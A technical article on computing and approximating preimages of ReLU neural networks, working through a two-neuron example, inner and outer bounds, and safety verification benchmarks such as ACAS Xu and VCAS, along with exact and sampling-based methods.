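# Computing neural network preimages: exact methods, #P-hardness and approximation

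## Preimages of neural networks: definitions and a small example

For a given neural network, the preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into that set. If a network steers a car and the chosen outputs are the ones that mean "go left", the preimage is every sensor reading on which the car goes left. If the chosen outputs are unsafe, the preimage is every input on which the network fails. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) uses preimages to find the states from which a controller will hit an obstacle one step later. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) uses them to examine what function a trained network has learned.

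Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard (roughly, at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula), so much of the work is on approximation. Some methods find sets that provably lie inside the preimage or provably contain it, for example by using linear relaxations of the network. Others rely on estimates from samples. A network with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand and shows most of the difficulties.

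### A network with two neurons

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The layers before the last are hidden layers, and each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron. The activation function here is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces all others with zero. A neuron is on when its ReLU input z is positive and off otherwise. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so it is affine (linear plus a constant).

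The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2 − 1/2

The output counts as unsafe when y ≥ 0.

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either copies its argument or returns zero, so the whole network is a single affine function. The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Even in a deep network, a linear region has flat sides, because each neuron's switching condition is linear in the input. This is true of the first layer directly. Inside a region, the first layer's outputs are affine in the input, so the second layer's conditions are also linear, and the same argument applies to each later layer. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a region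 with one linear inequality per hidden neuron.

A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron, though some authors call unbounded polyhedra polytopes as well. The simplest polytope is a box, such as the unit square, whose only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each input. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys how much of the theory of ReLU networks follows from this geometry.

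In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, and traced small errors in published work to confusion between them. The definition above is based on activation patterns. Others are based only on the function the network computes, so they may merge two neighbouring regions where that function is the same. In the example, both kinds of definition give the same four regions, because the network computes a different function on each.

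With s neurons there are at most 2^s patterns, though many of them may match no input. The two neurons here reach the maximum of four, because their switching lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles of area 1/4 that meet at the centre.

| h1 | h2 | Triangle | Conditions | Output y | Unsafe where | Unsafe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | −1/2 | nowhere | 0 |
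| on | off | top | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 3/2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2 | 1/16 |
| off | on | bottom | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 − 1/2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1/2 | 1/16 |
| on | on | right | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | 2·x1 − 3/2 | x1 ≥ 3/4 | 3/16 |

### The exact preimage

Write f for the network, C for the input domain (the bounded region of inputs under study) and O for the output set. The preimage is then

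f⁻¹(O) = {x in C : f(x) in O}.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) calls this the restricted preimage because it keeps only the inputs inside C. In the example, C is the unit square and O is the set of outputs with y ≥ 0.

The table gives the unsafe region one triangle at a time. In the left triangle y is −1/2 throughout, so nothing there is unsafe. In the top triangle the condition x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2 leaves a smaller triangle with corners (1/2, 1), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). Its base is 1/2 and its height is 1/4, so its area is 1/16. The unsafe part of the bottom triangle is the mirror image of this one, with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4) and the same area. In the right triangle the condition x1 ≥ 3/4 leaves a trapezium of width 1/4 whose parallel sides have lengths 1/2 and 1, so its area is 3/16. The total unsafe area is 5/16, or 31.25% of the square.

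Together, the three pieces look like a closing square bracket, with a vertical strip along the right edge from x1 = 3/4 to x1 = 1 and a small triangular prong pointing left at the top and another at the bottom. This shape is not convex. The points (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1) are both unsafe (y = 0 at each), but at their midpoint, the centre of the square, both neurons are off and y = −1/2. Since polytopes are convex, no single polytope equals this preimage, although a union of three does.

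The preimage in the example is a single piece, but a preimage can also consist of several separate pieces. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to imitate the parabola x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20, then computed which inputs it maps into the interval from 100 to 105. They found two separate intervals, about [−80.9, −77.4] and [68.5, 71.5]. For the true parabola, the intervals would be about [−45.8, −44.7] and [44.7, 45.8], so the network extrapolates badly beyond its training range. Evaluating a network at one point is easy, but Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) note in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* that for networks of realistic size, the preimage typically has no explicit description and takes a lot of computation to recover.

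Volumes and percentages only make sense if the input domain is bounded. Without the unit square, the example's unsafe set would extend to the right without end, since y keeps growing with x1. Forets and Schilling point out that preimages are usually unbounded without such a restriction, because a ReLU maps every negative number to zero, so even a single output value can have an unbounded preimage. In the example, the preimage of y = −1/2 is the entire left triangle, which would be an infinite wedge without the square.

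Considering only a threshold on one output loses little generality. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes the standard trick for an output set defined by linear inequalities, which is to append a linear layer that computes the left-hand side of each inequality. The conditions then become "every new output is at least zero".

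### The image, which most verifiers bound

The image, by contrast, is the set of outputs that the network produces from a given set of inputs. In the example, the image of the unit square is the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. This interval overlaps the unsafe outputs, so some input must be unsafe, but which inputs are unsafe, and how many, cannot be determined from the interval alone. Half of the interval's length is unsafe, but only 31.25% of the inputs are.

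Most verification research has nonetheless concentrated on the image, as Kotha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both note. This is sensible for yes/no questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, which awards ten points for a correct proof that a property holds and ten for a valid counterexample, with no extra points for finding every counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds through the network's layers and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

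CORA and NNV do not fit this division perfectly. CORA, which came sixth, encloses the set of outputs but also repeatedly tightens an enclosure of the unsafe inputs. NNV, which came fifth, can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs when a property fails, and that set is a preimage.

### Inner bounds, outer bounds and two error measures

When the exact preimage is infeasible to compute, a method can return a simpler set instead. The set is an under-approximation, or inner bound, if it lies entirely within the preimage. It is an over-approximation, or outer bound, if it contains the whole preimage. Both guarantees cover all points, including untested ones.

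In the example, the largest box that fits inside the preimage is the strip with x1 between 3/4 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. Its area is 1/4. The smallest box that contains the preimage has x1 between 1/2 and 1, and its area is 1/2. These two boxes are enough to conclude that between 25% and 50% of the square is unsafe.

Two numbers describe how good a returned set is. Coverage is the share of the preimage's volume that the set contains. The error rate is the share of the set's own volume that lies outside the preimage; some papers call it impurity. With S for the returned set and P for the preimage,

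- coverage = vol(S ∩ P) / vol(P)
- error rate = vol(S \ P) / vol(S)

where S ∩ P is the part the two sets share and S \ P is the part of S outside P. An inner bound has an error rate of zero by definition, and all its weakness shows up as missing coverage. An outer bound has full coverage, and its weakness shows up as error. A set that is neither can fall short on both counts, like the middle box below.

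| Returned box (x2 from 0 to 1) | Area | Coverage | Error rate | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 3/4 to 1 | 1/4 | 80% | 0% | inner bound |
| x1 from 5/8 to 1 | 3/8 | 95% | 20.8% | neither |
| x1 from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 100% | 37.5% | outer bound |

The outer box in the last row is the convex hull of the preimage, meaning the smallest convex set that contains it, because all four corners of the box are unsafe points. Any single convex outer bound therefore has an error rate of at least 37.5% in this example. Splitting the domain and bounding each part separately can reduce the error below this limit.

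Papers define coverage differently. The formula above follows *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues instead divide the whole volume of the returned set by the volume of the preimage. The two definitions agree for inner bounds, but for outer bounds the second ratio is at least 1, and for the outer box above it is 1.6. An outer bound with ratio r has an error rate of 1 − 1/r, so the ratio of 1.092 that Zhang and colleagues report for one outer bound on a small parking network corresponds to an error rate of about 8.4%.

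A nonempty preimage can also have zero volume. If the output counted as unsafe only when y ≥ 1/2, the preimage would be the right-hand edge of the square, which contains infinitely many unsafe inputs but has zero area. The safety property would fail even though the unsafe share of the domain would be 0%, and coverage would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

The choice of bound depends on how the set will be used. A controller that must stay away from dangerous states needs an outer bound on them, because missing a dangerous state could be fatal, while avoiding a safe one only restricts movement somewhat. Identifying regions that certainly fail requires an inner bound. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, describe an intermediate case in which they draw training examples from an approximate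 set of violations and check each one exactly before using it. Coverage matters more than purity here, because wrongly included points only waste some samples, while a missed region would leave its violations uncorrected.

### Soundness and completeness

Unlike coverage and error rate, which describe a single result, soundness and completeness describe a method. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines both for yes/no verification. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

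A simple bound on the example's image shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Each of h1 and h2 lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2 and y is at most 3/2. This bound is correct but loose, because h1 and h2 cannot both be 1 at the same input, and the true maximum of y is 1/2. A verifier that relied on this bound alone would be sound, because any output it ruled out would be impossible. It would not be complete, because it could not rule out y reaching 1, which never happens, and would have to return "unknown" or raise a false alarm.

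Zhang and colleagues extend the definitions of soundness and completeness to quantitative claims of the form "the network maps at least a share p of this input set into that output set". A sound method confirms such a claim only if it is true. A complete method always confirms or rejects the claim, and rejects it only if it is false. For example, the claim that at least 60% of the unit square is safe is true, because the safe share is 11/16, or 68.75%. The outer box from the table shows only that the half of the square outside it is safe. A sound method that had computed only this box could not yet confirm the claim, and would have to tighten the bound or answer "unknown".

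Sampling methods give a weaker guarantee. Marzari and colleagues ask for a set that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has coverage of at least c and an error rate of at most ε, where the user chooses δ, c and ε. Such a set may contain some wrong points and miss some right ones. The middle box in the table would be acceptable for c = 90% and ε = 25%, but not if ε were 10%.

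## Stating a safety property as a preimage question

A safety property of a neural network usually has the form "no input in C produces an output in U", where C is the input domain and U is a set of unsafe outputs. Such a property holds if and only if the preimage of U is empty:

f(x) is outside U for every x in C ⇔ f⁻¹(U) = ∅.

This follows directly from the definition. It is useful because it turns a claim about a network into a claim about a set, and a nonempty set has a size and a location. In the two-neuron example, the property "y never reaches 1" holds because y is at most 1/2 on the unit square. The property "y stays below 0" fails, and the preimage of the outputs that violate it is the bracket-shaped region of area 5/16.

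Verification tools search for violations of a safety property. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes a query as a precondition, which defines the input domain, and a postcondition, which usually defines the unwanted outputs. The tool looks for an input in that domain whose output meets the postcondition. SAT (satisfiable) means that a violation exists, and UNSAT means that the property holds.

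### Whether, how often and where

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) considers both DNN-Verification, the usual yes/no problem of deciding whether any input violates the property, and #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting the inputs that do. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) adds AllDNN-Verification, the problem of finding the set of all violating inputs.

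| Question | Formal problem | Correct answer | Answer for "y stays below 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a violation exist? | DNN-Verification | SAT, normally with one violating input, or UNSAT | SAT, for example at (1, 1/2), where y = 1/2 |
| How often do violations occur? | #DNN-Verification | the number of violating inputs, or the violation rate | 31.25% of the square |
| Where are they? | AllDNN-Verification | the complete set | one trapezium and two triangles |

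The second paper defines AllDNN-Verification for safe inputs and notes that the same definition works for unsafe ones. Clement and colleagues use the same name for exact preimage computation in general.

Counting needs a finite number of inputs, so the counting paper assumes that inputs lie on a grid as fine as the machine's number format. The violation rate is then the number of violating grid points divided by the number of grid points in the domain. With steps of 0.01, the unit square has 10,201 grid points, of which 3,276 (32.1%) violate the example's property. The violating region covers 31.25% of the square's area, and the gap between the two percentages shrinks as the grid gets finer.

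The full set of violations determines their count, and the count determines whether any exist. A volume does not always determine this, because a nonempty preimage can have zero volume. Knowing that a violation exists does not determine the count, and the count does not generally determine the set. For example, a verifier can answer SAT both for a network with violations in one small region and for a network that fails all over the domain. Marzari and colleagues point out that such answers cannot be used to rank the two networks by safety, while counts can.

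They also read the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct only if inputs are distributed uniformly over the domain. Real inputs seldom are. A small unsafe region that a robot visits constantly can matter more than a large one it never enters, so the location of violations matters as well as their number. Corsi and colleagues found that violations in their trained agents could cluster in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing was unlikely to find them, and that even a few had a major effect on safety.

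### Property 2 of ACAS Xu

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A prototype uses 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the encounter, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested an early verifier on these networks, and its ten safety properties are still in use.

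Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest of the five scores. The lowest score marks the best advice, so a violation means that the network ranks "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when there is little reason to manoeuvre.

Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks violate property 2. They ran the decision verifier α,β-CROWN on five networks. It returned a counterexample for three in about 8 seconds each, and proved the property for the other two in 74 and 85 seconds. Each counterexample shows the user one encounter that violates the property, but not how much of the domain does. The share estimated by sampling is roughly 5% or less for each of the three failing networks.

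The figure of 34 is probably too low. The 2023 table of violating networks includes network 3_3, even though the same paper's decision check proved the property for it. In the 2026 verification competition, if the ACAS Xu entries follow the usual order of properties and networks, tools found valid counterexamples to property 2 for 39 networks and proved it for the other six, including 3_3. The 39 include network 5_3 and five networks from the first group of nine, a group the 2023 table leaves out.

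### What decision verifiers manage in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN answered the yes/no question for 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) in the same competition's regular track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

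On the 39 violated instances of property 2, α,β-CROWN needed about half a second or less. For the two networks that had taken 74 and 85 seconds in 2023, it proved the property in 13 and 4 seconds. The hardware differs, and the competition subtracts a tool's start-up time. α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds to start, which may account for much of the earlier 8 seconds.

A network with over a hundred million parameters is no longer necessarily too large to verify. On an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances, each a check of whether changes to some or all of the pixels could alter the classification. It solved only 38 of 60 instances chosen partly for their difficulty, and 123 of 200 on small vision transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, and no tool produced a counterexample to any of them. However, the benchmark's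 designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. The organisers do this, and in 2026 they stopped allowing any tolerance on the input constraints. They have no comparable check for UNSAT answers, and list machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. α,β-CROWN had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers.

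### Which side to bound from

When the exact preimage is impractical to compute, a method should certify inputs as safe by over-approximating the unsafe preimage or under-approximating the safe one. The two are equivalent because if a set contains every unsafe input, every input in the domain outside that set is safe.

In the two-neuron example, the outer box with x1 ≥ 1/2 contains all the unsafe inputs, so a controller that avoids the box is safe. It also avoids some safe inputs, such as (0.6, 0.5).

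Suppose the designer uses the inner box with x1 ≥ 3/4 instead. The controller then accepts the unsafe input (0.6, 0.95), where y = 0.05. The two prongs that the box misses have a total area of 1/16, so one twelfth of the area that the controller treats as safe is unsafe. Over-approximating the safe set leads to the same mistake, because the smallest box around all the safe inputs runs from x1 = 0 to x1 = 3/4 and contains both prongs.

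The opposite swap is less dangerous but still wrong. If an engineer reports the outer box as a region where the network fails, the report is false for 37.5% of that region.

| Purpose | Bound to use | Effect of using the opposite bound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a system away from unsafe inputs | outer bound on the unsafe preimage | the system can enter unsafe inputs that the bound misses |
| Certify inputs as safe | inner bound on the safe preimage | some certified inputs are unsafe |
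| Prove that no violation exists | outer bound on the unsafe preimage, if it is empty | an empty inner bound proves nothing |
| Show that a whole region fails | inner bound on the unsafe preimage | some safe inputs count as failures |

A verifier can also use an outer bound on the outputs to get an inner bound on the safe inputs. If a set that encloses every output from a box of inputs contains no unsafe output, the whole box is safe.

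ε-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues propose for AllDNN-Verification, works from the inside of the output range. It samples inputs from a box and takes the smallest and largest outputs it sees as the estimated range, which makes each check cheap. The true range can be wider, however, so a box that passes may still contain violations. In the example, the corners (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give y = −1/2. A sample of just these two points would pass the entire square. The method's guarantee is therefore statistical: with a chosen confidence, at least a chosen fraction of the box is safe.

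### Uses in control, shielding and retraining

In control, the network often describes how a system moves from one state to the next. The preimage of a set of states is then the set of states from which the system enters that set one step later. Backward reachability analysis takes such preimages repeatedly, going back one more step each time.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses preimages to find regions of attraction, the sets of states from which a system settles at an equilibrium. It starts with a small region around the equilibrium whose states are known to settle there, then enlarges it by computing repeated preimages. An approximate method would need inner bounds for this task, because a wrongly included state might never settle, but outer bounds for a collision set. RPM is exact, so it can compute both kinds of set. The paper applies RPM to a learned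 oscillator model and to an aircraft that taxis by camera. On ACAS Xu, RPM found unsafe inputs faster than an earlier exact method, partly because it can stop at the first unsafe region.

A shield is a filter that replaces a controller's action when it would be unsafe. Marzari and colleagues suggest building shields from the set of violating inputs, and adding those inputs to the training data so that the next version of the network handles them correctly. Preimage bounds can also help certify image classifiers against adversarial patches.

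### Training safety certificates on enumerated violations

Clement and colleagues combine retraining and shielding in work from October 2026. They study Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a value for the worst constraint violation on the best-controlled path from that state. If the value is at most zero, the system can stay safe indefinitely from that state. Finding exact values requires too much computation for systems with many state variables, so researchers train a neural network V to approximate them. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the candidate safe region.

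Write F(x) for the next state under a fixed backup controller, and let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that x satisfies the safety constraint. The region is a valid certificate if every state in it meets two conditions:

- h(x) ≤ 0, so the state itself is safe
- V(F(x)) ≤ 0, so the next state is still in the region

The violations are the states x with V(x) ≤ 0 where h(x) > 0 or V(F(x)) > 0. Neural networks also model F and h, so finding the violations is a preimage problem. V is a valid certificate for those models exactly when the preimage is empty.

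The earlier training method searched for violations by following gradients, which finds isolated points near the starting point of each search. When the search found none, the method called a slow formal verifier, which often returned a violation that the search had missed, and training resumed. Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with an estimate of the whole violation set:

1. They sample states, label each one as violating or not, and train an ensemble of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes.
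2. They keep the boxes that the ensemble consistently classifies as violating, aiming to cover a set share of the violations.
3. They draw states from these boxes, discard those that do not violate either condition, and update V on the rest. If too few remain, they also search near known violations.
4. When several rounds in a row produce no violations, they call the formal verifier. It either certifies V, returns a counterexample for further training, or gives no answer, in which case training continues.

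They tested the method on five control tasks, with three random seeds each. The certified share below is the percentage of truly safe states that lie in the certified region. A state counts as truly safe if a 100-step simulation from it broke no constraint.

| Task | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
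| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car | none | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The clearest gains in certified share are on the robot arm and the race car. On the other three tasks, the differences are within the variation between seeds, and the main benefit is speed. The size of the time savings is also uncertain, because the gradient method's times on the unicycle and robot arm varied by more than their averages. Clement and colleagues attribute the weaker cart-pole result to their boxes, which fit its curved violation boundaries badly.

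A separate test replaced the enumerated boxes with uniform random sampling and left the rest of the training unchanged. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certificate within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration produced one after about 2,100. This supports the claim that enumeration helps because it shows where the violations are.

However, enumeration cannot certify the final network. It is designed to cover only part of the violation set (95% in one illustration), and it relies on samples, so it can miss a small pocket completely. An empty result therefore does not prove that the violation set is empty. Missing even one state matters because the safety argument proceeds step by step. It requires that the system start in the region and that every state in the region lead to another state in the region, so a single state that leads outside invalidates the argument.

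The final check is thus a DNN-Verification question, and Clement and colleagues give it to a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. The verifier represents the on/off state of each ReLU with a binary variable and searches the whole domain for a violation. With enumeration, the pendulum needed one call to the verifier and the robot arm about seven.

The certified network then serves as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the main controller's action would lead to. If V is at most zero there, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. In five simulated runs of the race car with randomly placed obstacles, the main controller alone crashed every time and the backup controller alone crashed four times. The shielded car never crashed, and the shield intervened 58% of the time on average. A physical car with the same certificate also drove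 around six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

The formal guarantee is narrower than these tests might suggest, because the verifier checked a neural model of the car under the backup controller, and the proof assumes that this model matches the real dynamics exactly within the certified region. The shield also brakes when the predicted state falls outside that region, where the guarantee does not apply.

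## Computing a preimage exactly

A ReLU network is a single affine function on each linear region, so the preimage of an output polytope contains at most one polytope per region. The exact preimage is the union of these polytopes, and an exact method has to find all of them. An older method works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. A newer method moves through the input domain from each region to its neighbours. Another approach ignores the regions and divides the domain into boxes until a decision verifier can settle every box, but the result is exact only up to the resolution of a grid.

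### Inverting one layer at a time

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) starts from the output set and computes preimages one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first. The set at each stage is a union of polyhedra. The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the method only needs a way to compute the preimage of one polyhedron under one layer.

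Affine layers are easy. If the layer computes y = Wx + a and the current set is {y : Ay ≤ b}, substitution gives

AWx ≤ b − Aa,

which is another polyhedron with the same number of inequalities. This works even when W has no inverse, because it only rewrites the conditions.

A ReLU layer with n neurons has 2^n activation patterns, and each is handled as a separate case. For a given pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then ReLU(z) = Dz, so this pattern's part of the preimage consists of all z with ADz ≤ b, z_i ≥ 0 for the neurons that are on, and z_i ≤ 0 for those that are off. The preimage of one polyhedron can therefore be a union of as many as 2^n polyhedra.

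In the two-neuron example, undoing the last layer turns y ≥ 0 into h1 + h2 ≥ 1/2. Undoing the two ReLUs, whose inputs are z1 and z2, splits this half-plane into four cases. Undoing the first layer then replaces z1 with x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 with x1 − x2.

| h1 | h2 | After undoing the ReLUs | After undoing the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0, z1 + z2 ≥ 1/2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2, x1 ≥ 3/4 |
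| on | off | z1 ≥ 1/2, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2, x1 ≤ x2 |
| off | on | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 1/2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 − x2 ≥ 1/2 |
| off | off | 0 ≥ 1/2, impossible | empty |

All three surviving pieces are unbounded. Clipping them to the unit square leaves the trapezium and the two triangles found earlier.

Forets and Schilling use the same procedure, which they trace to a 1999 algorithm by Maire for networks with sigmoid activations. They add a shortcut for the case where every neuron is off. The layer then outputs the zero vector for every input in the piece, so a single membership test shows whether all or none of the piece belongs to the preimage. In the last row of the table, the test is whether 0 + 0 ≥ 1/2.

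Working backwards can stop at the last layer. Forets and Schilling prove that their parabola network's output is positive for every real input. Its last layer multiplies three ReLU outputs by 1.92, 1.01 and 0.83 and adds 0.33. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the result is always at least 0.33. For outputs of zero or less, all eight cases are therefore empty, and the earlier layers do not need to be checked.

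More often, working backward is a handicap. Midway through the computation, the polyhedra are sets of hidden values, and nothing at that stage indicates which of those values real inputs can produce. A piece that is nonempty at the second layer can turn out to be empty at the first. In experiments on networks with many neurons per layer, Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the pieces were empty. The number of pieces can reach 2^(kn) for k layers of n neurons. Even on a network with two neurons per layer and leaky ReLUs (which have a small slope below zero), replacing the exact inversion of the activations with a box approximation made the computation about 100 times faster, but the result was coarser.

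The procedure extends beyond plain feed-forward networks to those with convolutions and average pooling, which are affine, and max pooling, which is a combination of affine maps and ReLUs. A final softmax does not change which output is largest, so Matoba and Fleuret drop it when only the decision matters. They also derive a formula for residual blocks.

### The VCAS benchmark

Aircraft collision avoidance is the usual test for exact preimages, because the networks are small and the inputs have a physical meaning. The decision logic of the ACAS X family is a large numeric table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) studies neural networks that replace such tables. Some of the networks give horizontal advice (turn left or right), and others, for the vertical system VCAS, give vertical advice (climb or descend).

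Matoba and Fleuret's plots show the horizontal system, using a network they deliberately made small. Julian and Kochenderfer's horizontal network had five layers of 25 neurons and agreed with the table 97% to 98% of the time. Matoba and Fleuret trained theirs to predict the best advisory directly rather than the scores, and used the left-right symmetry of the problem. With these changes, one layer of 16 neurons reached about 96% agreement. They also fixed the angle of approach, which left two inputs.

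Zhang and colleagues later ran the method on VCAS. Their version has nine networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons and nine outputs, one per advisory. The four inputs are the relative altitude of the two aircraft (−8,000 to 8,000 feet), the aircraft's own climb rate (−100 to 100 feet per second), the intruder's climb rate (fixed at 30 feet per second) and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (0 to 40 seconds). The output set contains all outputs in which the first advisory scores highest. They also ran the method on a network that assigns positions in a square to one of four parking lots. They say they gave this network only 20 hidden neurons so that the exact computation would be feasible.

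| Task | Hidden neurons | Activation patterns | Polytopes in the preimage | Time | Time per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, average of four output sets | 20 | 1,048,576 | 13 | 3,175 s | 3.0 ms |
| VCAS, average | 21 | 2,097,152 | 131 | 6,363 s | 3.0 ms |

The last column is the time divided by the number of patterns, and it is the same for both tasks. One extra neuron doubles the time, while the number of polytopes in the preimage hardly affects it. A parking preimage with 7 polytopes took 3,184 seconds and one with 20 took 3,197. The program thus seems to test every pattern one by one. At 3 milliseconds per pattern, a network with 40 neurons would take about a century. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that the method could not handle controllers with two layers of 64 neurons.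 The approximate methods that these papers propose take seconds on VCAS.

Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a preimage takes roughly as much computation as one decision query, since both must check every activation pattern in the worst case. This holds for the worst-case bound, but in practice decision queries now take far less computation, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample and can rule out large groups of patterns with a single bound.

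### Walking from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's Reachable Polyhedral Marching avoids the empty pieces by working in the input space, where every region it visits contains at least one input.

1. Choose an input, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. From the pattern, compute the network's affine function on that region and the region's inequalities, one per neuron.
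3. Work out which inequalities are actual faces of the region. The others are redundant.
4. Intersect the region with the inputs that its affine function sends into the output set. The result is one piece of the preimage, possibly empty.
5. For each face, find the activation pattern on the other side and add it to a list, unless it is already there. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2, until none are left.

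Neighbouring regions connect the whole domain, so the walk reaches all of them.

Step 3 accounts for most of the computation. To test whether an inequality aᵀx ≤ b is redundant, the method removes it and solves a linear program that maximises aᵀx subject to the remaining inequalities. The inequality is redundant if the maximum is at most b. In the worst case, this takes one linear program per neuron in every region, but a quick preliminary test with a bounding box can identify as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities.

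Flipping one neuron is not always enough in step 5. Two neurons can switch on the same boundary, and a later neuron whose ReLU input is zero throughout one region can start to vary in the next, once an earlier neuron has changed state. The method therefore recomputes the affected inequalities layer by layer.

Suppose the walk in the two-neuron example starts at (0.9, 0.5). Both neurons are on at this point, so the region is the triangle on the right, whose faces are x1 + x2 = 1, x1 = x2 and x1 = 1, the last being an edge of the square. The square's limit x2 ≥ 0 is redundant because x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 1 imply it. Crossing x1 + x2 = 1 leads to the bottom triangle, and crossing x1 = x2 leads to the top one. Both of these border the left triangle, which contains no unsafe points.

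The walk must also visit safe regions like this one, because a preimage can consist of separate pieces, as with the parabola network. A walk confined to unsafe regions would find only the piece it started in.

It can be stopped early, however, and still return the pieces found so far, whereas layer-by-layer inversion produces nothing usable until it finishes. It also needs little memory, since finished polytopes can be written to disk and only their activation patterns have to stay in memory. But it can be slower than other exact methods when the preimage is empty. On ACAS Xu, Vincent and Schwager's method took about twice as long as the fastest earlier exact method to certify that no unsafe inputs existed.

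The method also handles repeated time steps, because applying a network T times is the same as applying one network made of T copies end to end. For a learned model of a pendulum, the method computed forward and backward reachable sets over 50 steps in 87 seconds on a laptop.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all choices of weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs. This limit does not depend on the network's width or depth. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and five inputs, so 300 inequalities define each region, but on average no more than ten of them correspond to faces. Individual regions are therefore simple, and computing a preimage exactly is difficult because there are so many of them.

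### How many regions there are

In one hidden layer, each neuron switches on a hyperplane: a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three. Adding a line to a plane that already contains n − 1 lines creates at most n new regions, because the new line crosses each old one at most once. Starting from a single region, n lines give at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. For n neurons and d inputs, the same argument gives

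R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. The two-neuron example reaches the maximum, R(2, 2) = 4.

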